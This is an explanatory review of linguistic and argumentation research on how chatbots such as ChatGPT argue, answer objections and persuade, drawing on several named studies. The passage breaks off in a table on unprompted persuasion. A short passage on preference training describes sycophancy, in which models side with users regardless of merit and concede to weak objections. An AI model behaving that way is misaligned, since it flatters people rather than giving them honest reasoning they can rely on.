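# How chatbots build persuasive arguments and answer objections: the linguistic evidence

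## How to describe an argument and a reply to an objection

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots of the 2020s, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People use chatbots to look things up and draft letters, but also to discuss politics, health and moral questions. In these discussions, a chatbot often has to give reasons for a claim and answer a person who disagrees. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, linguists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how chatbots do this and whether arguing with them changes people's minds.

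Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from argumentation theory, the study of how people give and criticise reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. Argumentation is the exchange of reasons, especially where people doubt or disagree. When a speaker defends a conclusion against someone else, theorists call it the speaker's standpoint.

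### Standpoints, schemes and structures

Van Eemeren and Garssen's method in *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* begins with a standpoint and two roles. The protagonist must defend the standpoint, and the antagonist doubts or criticises it. The disagreement ends only when the protagonist gives up the standpoint or the antagonist stops doubting it. Students who learn the method examine each party's public commitments and leave private motives aside. This is convenient for studying chatbots, because an analyst can record that a chatbot asserted a claim and later withdrew it without settling whether the program believes anything.

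Speakers leave many premises unstated. In an example from van Eemeren and Garssen, someone dismisses a new novel because it is not about real life. The argument works only with the unstated premise that good books are about real life, and a critic may well prefer to attack that premise.

An argument scheme is the type of link between a reason and the standpoint. In an argument from sign, the reason is something that normally goes together with the conclusion. For example, a restaurant must be expensive because it has three Michelin stars. An argument from cause relies on one thing producing another. These arguments are common in debates about what to do, usually in the form "do this, because the result will be good", as when someone argues that hospitals should buy lifting machines because fewer nurses will then hurt their backs. An argument from analogy applies what is true of one case to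 a similar one, as in the argument that old people will accept a machine that helps them to stand because they already accept hearing aids, which are also machines. In an argument from authority, the reason is that an expert supports the standpoint.

Each scheme has its own critical questions. For the restaurant, a critic can ask whether places with three stars are always expensive. For the lifting machines, a critic can ask whether they prevent injuries, whether that result is worth having, and whether the machines have serious side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disputes over analogies are usually about whether the two cases are alike in the respect that matters. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) describes one theory on which merely asking a critical question defeats the argument until its defender answers,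 and a rival theory on which the questioner may have to produce evidence before the question counts against the argument. Because many users type only "How do you know?", anyone who scores a debate with a chatbot has to choose between these theories.

Reasons can also combine in different ways. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Labrie (2021) distinguish four structures in their work on doctor-patient consultations. The examples below adapt a dispute over disposable cups that van Eemeren and Garssen use in teaching.

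- Single argumentation has one reason: "We should switch to paper cups, because they are better for the environment."
- Multiple argumentation has several reasons, each of which the speaker offers as sufficient alone: "We should not switch: paper cups harm the environment, and they also cost too much."
- Coordinative argumentation has reasons that work only together: "We should not switch, because paper uses up trees and there is too little recycled paper to replace them."
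- Subordinative argumentation has a reason that supports another reason: "Paper cups are better for the environment, because they are biodegradable."

How much harm a good objection does depends on the structure of the argument. In multiple argumentation, a speaker who has lost the point about cost can still rely on the point about the environment. In the coordinative example, the remark about trees would have little force if recycled paper were plentiful. In a subordinative chain, an antagonist who has disproved the environmental claim does not need to address biodegradability. Speakers sometimes signal which structure they intend, but otherwise the analyst has to decide. Chatbots often answer in lists, which look like multiple argumentation even when the items depend on each other.

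### Five replies to one objection

An objection is anything the other party says against the standpoint or the reasons for it. Some philosophers use the word more strictly, only for arguments. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, prefers the broad sense, in which a critical question or a complaint about procedure can also be an objection.

The following exchange is invented, but its topic comes from a study at Sapienza University of Rome. A user tells a chatbot to argue that care homes should use robots to help look after elderly residents. This is an assigned position because the user chose it, rather than an opinion the chatbot offered unprompted. The chatbot argues that robots can lift residents safely and remind them to take their medicine at any hour, even when a home is short of staff. The user objects that robots will make old people lonelier.

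The objection has one stated premise, that robots will increase loneliness. It also needs an unstated one, roughly that care homes should not adopt anything that makes their residents lonelier.

The chatbot could answer with a rebuttal, offering evidence that the stated premise is false: "In homes that tried robots, residents talked to each other more than before, because the robot gave them something to talk about." This evidence is invented, like the rest of the exchange. If the evidence in a rebuttal is good, the objection fails and the standpoint stays the same. But a rebuttal with fabricated evidence has the same form and may sound just as convincing, so nobody can judge a rebuttal without checking the facts.

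With an undercutter, the chatbot denies that the stated premise counts against the standpoint, without disputing the premise itself: "Even if some residents do feel lonelier, that is a reason to arrange more visits. It is no reason to leave them without help in getting out of bed." This reply leaves open whether robots cause loneliness. Austhink's *Premise and Inference Rebuttals* (2006), a lesson in an argument tutorial, illustrates the same move with a sceptic who argues that since NASA cannot produce photographs of the equipment on the Moon, astronauts never landed there. The person answering disputes the conclusion drawn from the missing photographs, but not that they are missing.

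The idea of undercutting goes back to the philosopher John Pollock, whose best-known example Walton analyses. An observer sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. This takes away the observer's reason for the conclusion but does not show that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. Walton treats undercutters as one kind of rebuttal, so a count of rebuttals by his definition will be higher than a count of replies that dispute a premise.

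Some replies fit neither description. A chatbot that writes "Safety matters more than company" concedes that robots cause loneliness and that loneliness matters, but claims that safety matters more. Researchers who sort replies into categories have to decide beforehand where such replies belong.

In a partial concession, the chatbot accepts part of the objection and restates its standpoint so that the objection no longer applies: "You are right that a robot is no substitute for company. Homes should use robots for lifting and reminders, and let the staff spend the time they save talking with residents." The objection has led the chatbot to defend a narrower standpoint than "care homes should use robots".

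Replies differ in how much they narrow the original argument. In *Responding To Objections*, Johnson (2006) separates small repairs, which preserve what Johnson calls the integrity of an argument, from revisions so large that they produce a new argument. In one example, a Canadian senator defends the city of Windsor against a novelist's description of it as grimy. If a critic points out that Windsor's fine flower park consists mostly of roses, the senator can speak of rose gardens instead and keep the argument. But if the critic shows that the city's schools, which the senator also praised, fall below the provincial standard, the senator has to drop that premise, which leaves a different argument. For Johnson, an objection is strong to the extent that it forces changes of this size. By that measure, the chatbot's concession about robots required little change, because the chatbot had argued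 from lifting and medicine and had never claimed that a robot would keep anyone company.

In a full concession, the chatbot accepts the objection and withdraws its standpoint: "You are right. If robots leave residents lonelier, care homes should not use them." Johnson describes a related case in which an arguer finds an objection fatal and abandons the argument. If the argumentation was multiple, the speaker can drop that argument and keep the standpoint on the strength of another. The wording of a full concession does not show whether the objection justified it. In this exchange the user gave no evidence, so a chatbot that conceded immediately would have conceded too early.

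Finally, the chatbot could use a character counterattack: "People who say this have usually never worked a night shift in a care home." This attacks the user's credibility but addresses neither premise, so the objection remains unanswered. Van Eemeren and Garssen treat a personal attack as a breach of the rule that neither party may prevent the other from putting forward or questioning a standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, counts personal criticism as relevant when an argument rests on the authority of an expert or a witness. If the user had written "I am a nurse, and I can tell you that robots make people lonelier", the chatbot could fairly have asked about the user's experience.

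Dismissing an objection without explanation is hardly better than answering it with an insult. Johnson expects anyone who denies the force of an objection to say why. He criticizes the philosopher John Searle for answering a detailed critique with a footnote that called its conclusion unwarranted but gave no reasons.

### Politeness, certainty and the three appeals

A speaker can word any of these replies gently or bluntly. ICAR's *Objection*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, describes objections as politely worded refutations that may be just as forceful. The most influential explanation of why speakers soften their replies is the politeness theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed in the 1980s. Its central idea is "face", the image of themselves that people want others to respect. According to eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, Brown and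 Levinson took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and it resembles the meaning of "face" in "to save face" and "to lose face". EBSCO's *Politeness theory* distinguishes positive face, the wish for approval and acceptance, from negative face, the wish to act freely and without imposition. A chatbot threatens users' positive face when it tells them they are wrong, and their negative face when it tells them what to do.

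Brown and Levinson describe several ways to handle such a threat. The chatbot could rebut the loneliness objection baldly ("That is false"). It could show approval first ("I can see how much you care about this, but the evidence points the other way"), or show deference ("I may be mistaken, but I believe the evidence points the other way"). Or it could hint ("It might be interesting to see what happened in homes that tried robots") and leave the user to draw the conclusion. Because the disagreement is the same in each case, a study of politeness and a study of argument can judge the same reply differently. Dimitrova-Galaczi cautions in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that scholars have no uniform definition of politeness, because they are torn between what holds in all languages and what is particular to each. A list of polite phrases that works for English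 may therefore miss much in Italian or Chinese.

Hedges are words that weaken a claim, such as "perhaps", "may" or "it seems". Boosters, such as "clearly" or "undoubtedly", strengthen it. A writer may use "perhaps" to admit real uncertainty or to spare the reader's feelings. Software can easily count the word, but identifying its purpose requires a reader or a second measure of what the writer had grounds to assert.

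A much older scheme, from Aristotle's writings on rhetoric, sorts persuasion by what the speaker appeals to. Speakers appeal to character (*ethos*) when they give the audience reasons to trust them, for instance by showing expertise or fairness. They appeal to emotion (*pathos*) when they put the audience in a mood that favours the conclusion, perhaps by describing an old man waiting alone on the floor for help. They appeal to reasoning (*logos*) when they offer premises that support the conclusion.

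### How a chatbot comes to hold a position

Some earlier debating programs chose their replies from an explicit map of arguments. In the maps that Castagna and colleagues describe, each argument is a point, and arrows show which arguments attack which. An argument counts as justified only if the map contains a defence against its attackers. Such programs may also follow formal rules about who may make which move and when. Ordinary ChatGPT-style models are not built with such a map.

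The model works on one long text, which begins with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request, the conversation so far and the latest objection. From this text, the model calculates how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Many recent models also write out preliminary working before the reply that the user sees. The objection about loneliness influences the answer as everything else in the text does, by changing which continuations are probable.

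Models learn what arguments look like from books and websites, but developers have to train them further to be pleasant partners in a discussion. In preference training, human or automated raters compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This shapes the chatbot's tone, including how readily it thanks users for their objections and how often it hedges. But raters may favour answers that agree with them, and the model may then learn to side with users regardless of the merits of what they say, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, it may fully concede a point in response to a weak objection.

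An assigned position is one more line of text in the chatbot's input. If the user replaces "defend care robots" with "oppose care robots", the same model will argue the other side, and may well give loneliness as its main reason. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but a chatbot can defend either side of an ordinary controversy. Its arguments under instruction are therefore poor evidence of how it would answer an open question, and a finding about "ChatGPT's opinion" means little without the exact instructions.

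### Kinds of study

The methods for studying arguments and replies differ in what they can establish. Workshop slides from USI, a Swiss university, call an analysis of a single text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, "hardly significant". That is fair if the aim is to say how language models argue in general, but a single text can still show which features are worth counting in many others. Experiments with human listeners may not show how people respond outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that good arguments do sway people in the laboratory, but adds that elsewhere much depends on the topic, how entrenched a belief is and whether the listener trusts the speaker.

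| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close reading | Analyse the premises, schemes and replies in a few texts | How an argument works and where it is weak | How common the pattern is |
| Counts of strategies | Mark named persuasion techniques, such as logical appeal or encouragement, in many texts | How often each technique occurs, and how speakers differ | Whether a technique changes minds |
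| Staged objections | Put prepared objections to a chatbot and classify its replies | Which replies it gives, and whether it keeps its standpoint | How it answers objections that users think of themselves |
| Formally judged debates | Have chatbots debate under fixed rules before judges | Who argues better by those rules | Whether ordinary listeners would change their minds |
| Randomised experiments | Assign people to different conversations by chance and compare their opinions afterwards | Whether a conversation, or one feature of it, caused a change of opinion | Whether the effect would be the same in everyday use |
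| Observation outside experiments | Collect conversations and posts that people produced for their own purposes | What people and chatbots do when no experimenter sets the task | What caused a change of mind |

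## Close readings of texts in which ChatGPT argues a case

Before large language models, programs that generated arguments usually worked in one field, such as medicine, and followed argument schemes that their designers had fixed. GPT-3 could write about anything and had no fixed schemes. In September 2020 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an opinion piece written by GPT-3. The editors had asked the program to explain why people have nothing to fear from artificial intelligence, and assembled the piece from several of its outputs. The piece gave argumentation theorists a chance to try their methods on a machine's arguments.

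One such method first identifies the type of an argument and then tests its process, reasoning and expression. In the Guardian piece, GPT-3 writes that it has no desire to wipe out humans. The only support for this claim is GPT-3's own word, so it is an argument from authority in which GPT-3 is the authority. The argument passes the process test, which is whether it respects the rules of a fair discussion, because it addresses a fear that readers may have and leaves them free to disagree. The reasoning test applies the critical questions for that type of argument, in this case whether the source is in a position to know. The argument fails this test because the editors had told the program which conclusion to reach, and it would probably have written the same thing whether or not it was true. The expression test is whether any words are unclear or misleading. "Desire" is one, since it is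 unclear what it would mean for a program that predicts text to want something. The method shows where an argument goes wrong, but it is slow, and in this case the editors' cuts also shaped the text.

### The six-paragraph plan

*How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025), a study from Sapienza University of Rome, examines a larger set of texts: 62 essays that ChatGPT wrote in April 2025. Each of the 62 participants, master's students of English and Anglo-American studies who were mostly not native English speakers, pasted a fixed prompt into the free version of ChatGPT. One group's prompt asked whether "we" should incentivize the use of robots to care for the elderly, and the other group's asked whether a four-day working week increases or decreases productivity. The researchers wanted topics that would interest people without polarizing them, so that readers would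 be open to changing their minds.

Both prompts requested about 3,000 characters of argument in support of "a specific opinion", without naming the opinion. ChatGPT therefore chose which side to argue, although the paper refers to the thesis that ChatGPT "was tasked to defend". It argued in favour on both topics. The question about robots may have encouraged this, because it mentions only one policy.

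The two language specialists on the team read all the texts but analysed only six in depth, all about care robots. They found the same plan in most of the essays on that topic: an introduction that ends with the standpoint, two paragraphs of reasons, two paragraphs that combine support with answers to objections, and a conclusion that repeats the standpoint. A few essays had five or seven paragraphs instead of six.

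The introductions are especially alike. One begins "As populations age worldwide, societies are facing unprecedented challenges", and another has "As the global population ages, societies face growing challenges". Raffini and colleagues count only six exceptions to the opening with "As" among 32 texts (elsewhere they count 31). This opening puts the ageing population in a subordinate clause, which presents it as something the reader already knows and makes what follows look like its natural consequence. The first student's text goes on to a forecast from the World Health Organization, the difficulty of meeting the demand for care, and robots as "a potential solution". The researchers observe that, despite the neutral tone, the choice of facts is slanted, since all of them prepare the reader for the standpoint.

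ChatGPT takes the firm standpoint that society should incentivize care robots because they could relieve the shortage of caregivers, make care safer and more efficient, and help old people to stay independent. The next three paragraphs develop these reasons in the same order. The argumentation is multiple, meaning that each reason supports the standpoint separately, and the scheme is causal, meaning that each reason is an effect the robots could have. The paragraph on safety, for example, relies on machines not tiring or losing concentration. A robot can therefore watch a resident all night, but a critic could still ask how reliably it recognises a fall.

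These reasons also don't fully answer the prompt, which asked about incentives. They show at most that care robots are useful. Someone could accept all three and still oppose a subsidy, on the grounds that care homes will buy useful machines anyway. The argument needs the unstated premise that too few homes would buy them without help. This gap is easy to miss because the essay is orderly and includes every paragraph announced in its plan.

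### Objections that ChatGPT raises itself

ChatGPT raises the first objection in the introduction of the same essay, in the clause "While concerns exist regarding ethical implications and emotional connection". It then states its standpoint in the main clause, without yet answering the concerns. Raffini and colleagues note that ChatGPT mentions the contrary view there only to overturn it, which gives the standpoint more emphasis.

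The fourth paragraph contains a proper rebuttal of the belief that robots might isolate old people. ChatGPT says "many studies suggest" that robots designed for conversation can reduce loneliness and depression. The essay does not name any of the studies, so a reader cannot check whether they exist or whether they tested robots that lift people out of bed.

In the fifth paragraph, ChatGPT responds to the criticism that robotic care may dehumanize the elderly or lead to emotional neglect. It concedes that machines cannot replace human warmth, but writes that this "should not preclude the use of robotic assistance altogether" and calls for "a balanced, complementary approach". Raffini and colleagues consider this the weakest passage in the essay. In their view, ChatGPT follows a form that requires an answer to critics at this point, but does not provide the content for one.

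In the terms of the previous section, the reply is a partial concession, and it defends a much weaker standpoint than the original. ChatGPT first argued that society should *encourage* care robots. In reply to the critics, it argues only against ruling the robots out altogether, which the critics, as ChatGPT presents them, never proposed. A person could accept the whole reply and still think that the risk of neglect is a good reason not to pay homes to buy robots. ChatGPT nevertheless reaffirms its original standpoint in the conclusion, without adjusting it for the concession.

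A writer who raises an objection also chooses its wording and strength. ChatGPT could give the critics a general worry about dehumanization and leave out objections that are harder to answer, such as evidence from a care home where staff visited residents less often after the robots arrived. These essays therefore show little about how ChatGPT answers an objection someone else raises.

### Antithesis, pairs and lists of three

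Raffini and colleagues describe the essays' language as neutral and easy to follow, with few figures of speech. Most of the metaphors are dead, meaning so common that readers no longer notice them, as in "help fill the gap". One essay on the working week uses the stock phrase "work smarter, not harder". The researchers give examples of each feature but no counts, so their claim of a "very low rate" of figurative language rests on their impression from reading the essays.

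Antithesis, the placing of two opposites side by side, is the main exception. In one essay, ChatGPT calls robot care "not a futuristic fantasy but a present-day necessity", and in another it says robot care is "not just a technological choice – it is a social necessity". Raffini and colleagues judge the figure effective because it stresses the key contrast. It can also make a claim look better defended than it is. In both examples, ChatGPT denies something, as if answering an opponent, and then declares a necessity without giving a reason for it. The first essay also calls for a "complementary" use of robots, which does not fit well with describing robot care as a necessity.

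The second example resembles epanorthosis, a classical figure in which speakers correct themselves to use a stronger expression. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) treats it as a figure that language models overuse and discusses how to reduce it.

The essays are also full of pairs, such as "ownership and accountability", and lists of three, which rhetoricians call tricolons. A typical list is "Robots do not require wages, benefits, or rest". Raffini and colleagues think these patterns make the arguments clearer, more memorable and apparently more objective. This is plausible, but they surveyed readers about the topics, not the phrasing, so their results can't confirm it. The list about wages also leaves out the price of the robots. Asked beforehand what worried them about care robots, participants mentioned high initial costs 21 times.

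### How the readers' opinions changed

Participants filled in a questionnaire before and after reading their essay. The paper's figures for the care robots are slightly inconsistent. The survey section reports that 18 readers saw more benefits afterwards and 12 had not changed their view, while a later table and the discussion give 16 who saw more benefits, 12 who had not changed and two who saw fewer. The 18 seems to include the two who saw fewer, so the table below uses the later figures. The paper also says that nine readers had fewer concerns about robots but lists only eight. The totals come to 61 readers, although 62 took part.

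| After reading the essay | Care robots | Four-day week |
|---|---|---|
| Saw more benefits | 16 | 16 |
| Saw the same benefits | 12 | 15 |
| Saw fewer benefits | 2 | 0 |
| Had fewer concerns | 9 (or 8) | 9 |
| Had the same concerns | 14 | 19 |
| Had more concerns | 7 | 3 |

Many readers of the robot essays accepted new benefits without giving up their worries. Of the 16 who saw more benefits, seven had the same concerns as before and one had more. The eight readers listed with fewer concerns had already thought such technology at least fairly useful, and none had opposed robots in old people's homes.

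The average ratings are less clear than the paper suggests. On a five-point scale, the rating for the usefulness of technology in supporting elderly people rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but agreement that robots could assist them in their homes fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6. With about 30 readers, either difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement that a four-day week raises productivity rose from 3.9 to 4.5, but this group already liked the idea.

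Raffini and colleagues suggest that people resist persuasion on ethical issues, and that strong rhetoric avoiding such issues may make readers trust a text less. Their data are compatible with this, but also with simpler explanations. Before reading, the robot group had ticked 128 concerns and only 80 benefits, and reduced social contact was among the most common concerns. The essay responds to that concern with unnamed studies and a call for balance, which give a worried reader little reason to relax. Its mention of dehumanization may also have drawn attention to the problem for some of the seven readers whose concerns grew. The topics differ too, since one question is about what society should do and the other is about what happens to productivity.

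The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's arguments from the effect of reading anything on the topic or of answering similar questions twice. Readers also judged for themselves whether their opinions had changed, and people do not always remember accurately what they used to think.

### How students argue the same kind of case

Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, compared ChatGPT with human writers, which the Sapienza study did not do. They looked at one aspect of argument, how writers address their readers. They took 145 argumentative essays by British students from an existing collection, on topics such as transport, boxing, fox hunting and the lottery, and had GPT-4 write 145 essays on the same topics. One of their prompts told the model that it was competent in academic writing and asked for 16 persuasive essays on transport,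 each about 500 words long.

The researchers searched both sets for about 100 engagement markers, which are expressions that writers use to involve readers, and checked every hit in context. The table gives the number per 1,000 words.

| Engagement marker | Example | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of the reader | "we", "you" | 2.20 | 6.39 |
| Directive | "we need to", "consider" | 1.84 | 6.12 |
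| Appeal to shared knowledge | "traditionally", "of course" | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Question | "But are we right to blame him?" | 0.08 | 1.72 |
| Personal aside | "(hopefully in the near future)" | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| All markers | | 5.40 | 16.99 |

The students used about three times as many markers overall as ChatGPT. (The paper's first table counts 499 mentions of the reader by students, but a second implies 799, which would widen the gap.) ChatGPT wrote no personal asides and only six questions in 145 essays, while the students wrote 134 questions. The shortage of questions matters for argument because students often use them to voice doubts the reader may have. One student asks whether people should have the right to "buy" themselves a baby, briefly treating the issue as open, before answering "I think so". Judging by the Sapienza essays, ChatGPT usually writes about what "critics argue" instead,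 which attributes the doubt to a third party.

ChatGPT came closest to the students in appeals to shared knowledge, but nearly all of its appeals referred to what is common or traditional. It never used words such as "obviously" or "of course" to present a step in the reasoning as self-evident, as the students did in about a third of their appeals. Jiang and Hyland connect this with reports that ChatGPT struggles with analytical thinking. The absence of these words seems weak evidence for that, since a writer who avoids "obviously" may simply be more careful. ChatGPT also uses such words elsewhere, as in the Sapienza essay, where the reply to critics begins with "Of course".

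Jiang and Hyland caution that more markers do not make a better essay. Research articles contain even fewer than ChatGPT's essays do. The comparison between the students and ChatGPT is also uneven. Some of the students were looking forward to the completion of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, so their essays were about thirty years old. Jiang and Hyland attribute ChatGPT's low numbers to its lack of a particular audience, but the transport prompt did not say who would read the essays, and they did not test whether describing an audience would have raised the numbers.

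A companion study, *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025), found that ChatGPT's essays also contained fewer hedges, boosters and expressions of attitude than students' essays, and were more impersonal as a result. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) similarly concludes from five such comparisons that ChatGPT does well at fluency and coherence but less well at taking a stance and engaging the reader.

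### Essays meant to win over an opponent

Rogerian argument focuses on how the writer treats the other side. It is named after the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought that people stop listening when they feel judged. The writer restates the opponent's view fairly, shows sympathy for the feelings behind it, and looks for common ground before presenting a different view. If ChatGPT's six-paragraph plan leaves room for critics only near the end, a Rogerian assignment should make it address them earlier and more fully.

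Fredrick (2025), in *Student vs. ChatGPT in Rogerian Argument*, compared 12 essays by ChatGPT 4.0 with 24 by second-year university students, on topics including deer culling, vegetarianism and professional dress. The students wrote over four weeks in a browser that blocked AI tools. Fredrick rated each essay low, middle or high on three features. Concession meant acknowledging what the opponent had contributed to the writer's understanding. Steelmanning meant offering the opponent a stronger argument for their own view. Assimilation meant moving from the opponent's view to the writer's with as little contrast as possible.

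All 12 ChatGPT essays rated low on concession, compared with 11 of the 24 student essays; six student essays rated high. On steelmanning, one ChatGPT essay and three student essays rated high. Ten more student essays rated in the middle, but no other ChatGPT essay did. On assimilation, two of the 12 ChatGPT essays and eight of the 24 student essays rated high. These numbers come from the paper's summary table, and a few numbers in the text differ from it.

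ChatGPT was polite throughout. It told an opponent of deer culling, "you're driven by compassion and respect for all life forms". Fredrick objects that this compliments the opponent without showing that the opponent's arguments had any effect. A student writing on the same topic thanked the opponent for raising the issue, which had led the student to read more about it. On the British Museum, ChatGPT wrote "While I respect the value the British Museum brings" and immediately argued for returning the artefacts. Fredrick finds that this construction, which also appears in the Sapienza essay as "While concerns exist", sharpens the contrast when it should soften it.

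Fredrick's standard for concession is much stricter than the partial concession described earlier, which requires granting only part of an objection. It also favours the students, who had weeks to read and change their minds. ChatGPT had only a prompt, so it could have met the standard only by inventing a history of learning from the opponent. Steelmanning is a fairer test because it requires no such history. ChatGPT steelmanned successfully once, in an essay on blindness, where it imagined a sculptor who finds that "true creation begins in darkness".

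Fredrick also ran the essays through Diction 7.2, a program that scores texts by matching their words against lists. The scores are hard to interpret. For instance, ChatGPT's average for words about groups is 85, yet 11 of its 12 essays supposedly fall below a normal range of 6 to 20. Fredrick's readings of the passages are more useful than these scores.

### Newer models

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent to these close readings for the models of 2026, though it is a much larger comparison. The researchers collected 1,039 short essays by invited writers from 195 New York Times debates, and longer essays from 61 Boston Review forums. They put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. A smaller Gemini model then did most of the reading, extracting and comparing the arguments.

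The sameness that Raffini and colleagues noticed in one chatbot also appeared across models from different companies. In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments had no close match among the other writers in the same debate. When each of the five models contributed its most representative argument, only 3.4% had no match. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others wrote about religious purification or cultural differences in what counts as clean.

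Some of the human variety probably comes from editors, since a newspaper that invites several people to a debate will try to avoid getting the same essay twice. But even when the main argument was the same, only 9.1% of the models' supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of people's. The models tended to give general support, as when Claude wrote that "research indicates" that sex offenders have lower recidivism rates than other felons. People more often named a case, such as Hurricane Sandy in an argument about flood protection. The 2025 essay on care robots also relied on general support, citing "many studies" without naming any.

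The newer models' essays also follow a regular plan, though it differs somewhat from the earlier one. They tend to open with the standpoint, give reasons and end with a proposal. In the newspaper debates, a supporting paragraph led directly to a proposal 29.4% of the time in the models' essays and 12.3% in the human ones, while human writers more often added another paragraph of support. These figures are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 83 paragraphs by their role in the argument and agreed completely on only 54.2% of them, and the Gemini model matched their final labels on 51.3%.

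The prompt explains part of the uniformity. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which was above the human level. Each model still found only about half the distinct arguments people had made, and the paragraph order changed little. A set of essays from one fixed prompt, like the Sapienza set, will therefore exaggerate how similar ChatGPT's main arguments have to be, but perhaps not how similar its essay plans are.

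Preference training may be another cause. Kim and colleagues took pairs of essays with the same main argument, one written by a human and one by a model, and ran them through two programs trained on human ratings to score answers. Both programs scored the model's essay higher in every debate. Developers use such scores to train chatbots, so this preference could reinforce the pattern, although Kim and colleagues did not trace it through any model's training.

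The stylistic habits also persist. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 150 human texts from before ChatGPT's release. The models used lists of three at nearly twice the rate of expert writers and asked rhetorical questions at less than half the human rate.

The models' essays contained twice as many signs as the human essays of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, meaning language that sounds uncertain without saying what the uncertainty is about or what evidence it rests on. This seems to contradict the finding that ChatGPT hedges less than students, but the two studies measured different things. A writer can use "may" and "perhaps" sparingly and still make vague remarks about how complex an issue is. Bakhshi had also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly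 with uncertainty", while the human writers had received no such request.

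## Counts of persuasion strategies in large sets of texts and conversations

Close reading is too slow to establish how often chatbots use a persuasion strategy, so researchers also count strategies in hundreds or thousands of texts, sometimes including conversations in which nobody asked for an argument. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted the strategies that chatbots use in reply to ordinary requests for information and advice.

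### How a count is made

To count persuasion techniques, Poungpeth and colleagues used an existing list of 40, grouped into 15 families. In a logical appeal, the chatbot explains its reasoning step by step, and in evidence-based persuasion it gives facts or statistics. Framing means presenting a situation in a way that favours a particular response, as when a chatbot tells a smoker worried about smoking deaths that "the good news" is how much quitting reduces the risk. Other techniques, such as encouragement and affirmation, have more to do with how the user feels.

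Next, two people label a sample of texts, to check that the labels don't depend too much on who is reading. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading here, because two annotators will usually agree that a rare technique is absent. Researchers therefore use a score called kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators read 53 chatbot responses, the number in this study. Each marks a rare technique in two responses, but only one response is the same. They still give the same answer for 51 of the 53 responses, or 96%. But if they had each marked two responses at random, they would have agreed on about 93% on average, so kappa is only 0.48.

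Poungpeth and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 over all labels together, but their average kappa for individual techniques was 0.60. The first figure mostly reflects common techniques, which supply most of the labels, while the second gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones such as logical appeal. The annotators therefore seem to have agreed well about common techniques and much less well about some rare ones. If a technique occurs only once or twice in 53 responses, a single disagreement can reduce its kappa to zero, so the percentages for rare techniques are much less reliable than the one for logical appeal. The annotators also seem to have discussed their disagreements before the final calculation, so their independent agreement may have been lower.

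Finally, a language model labels the remaining texts. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash after testing three models against the human labels. Its accuracy on the chatbot responses was 98.1%, which seems to mean that at least one of its labels was right in 52 of the 53 responses. Its precision, the share of its labels that matched a human label, was only 58.3%, even though the researchers accepted a label if either annotator had used it. On a sample of comments by people, accuracy was 73.3% and precision 60.8%.

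Gemini could label each turn (one message by one speaker) with at most three techniques. A figure of 69% for logical appeal thus means that it was among the most prominent techniques in 69% of turns. If a long reply used five techniques, the count omits at least two.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Poungpeth and colleagues took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. They turned each post into a one-sentence question, such as why so many more people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. They put the 40 questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3.

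A language model also played the user, following one of 15 response styles. Some simulated users asked for facts or advice, others vented their feelings or told anecdotes, and two kinds were quarrelsome. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles and five chatbots produced 3,000 conversations. The researchers then ran the same combinations with chatbots instructed to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

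Without that instruction, 7,654 of the 7,657 chatbot turns contained at least one technique. The table compares the most notable techniques with those in 372 comments people wrote under the original posts. Some of its percentages come from adding or subtracting the differences the paper reports.

| Technique | Chatbots without instruction | Chatbots told to persuade | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
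| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

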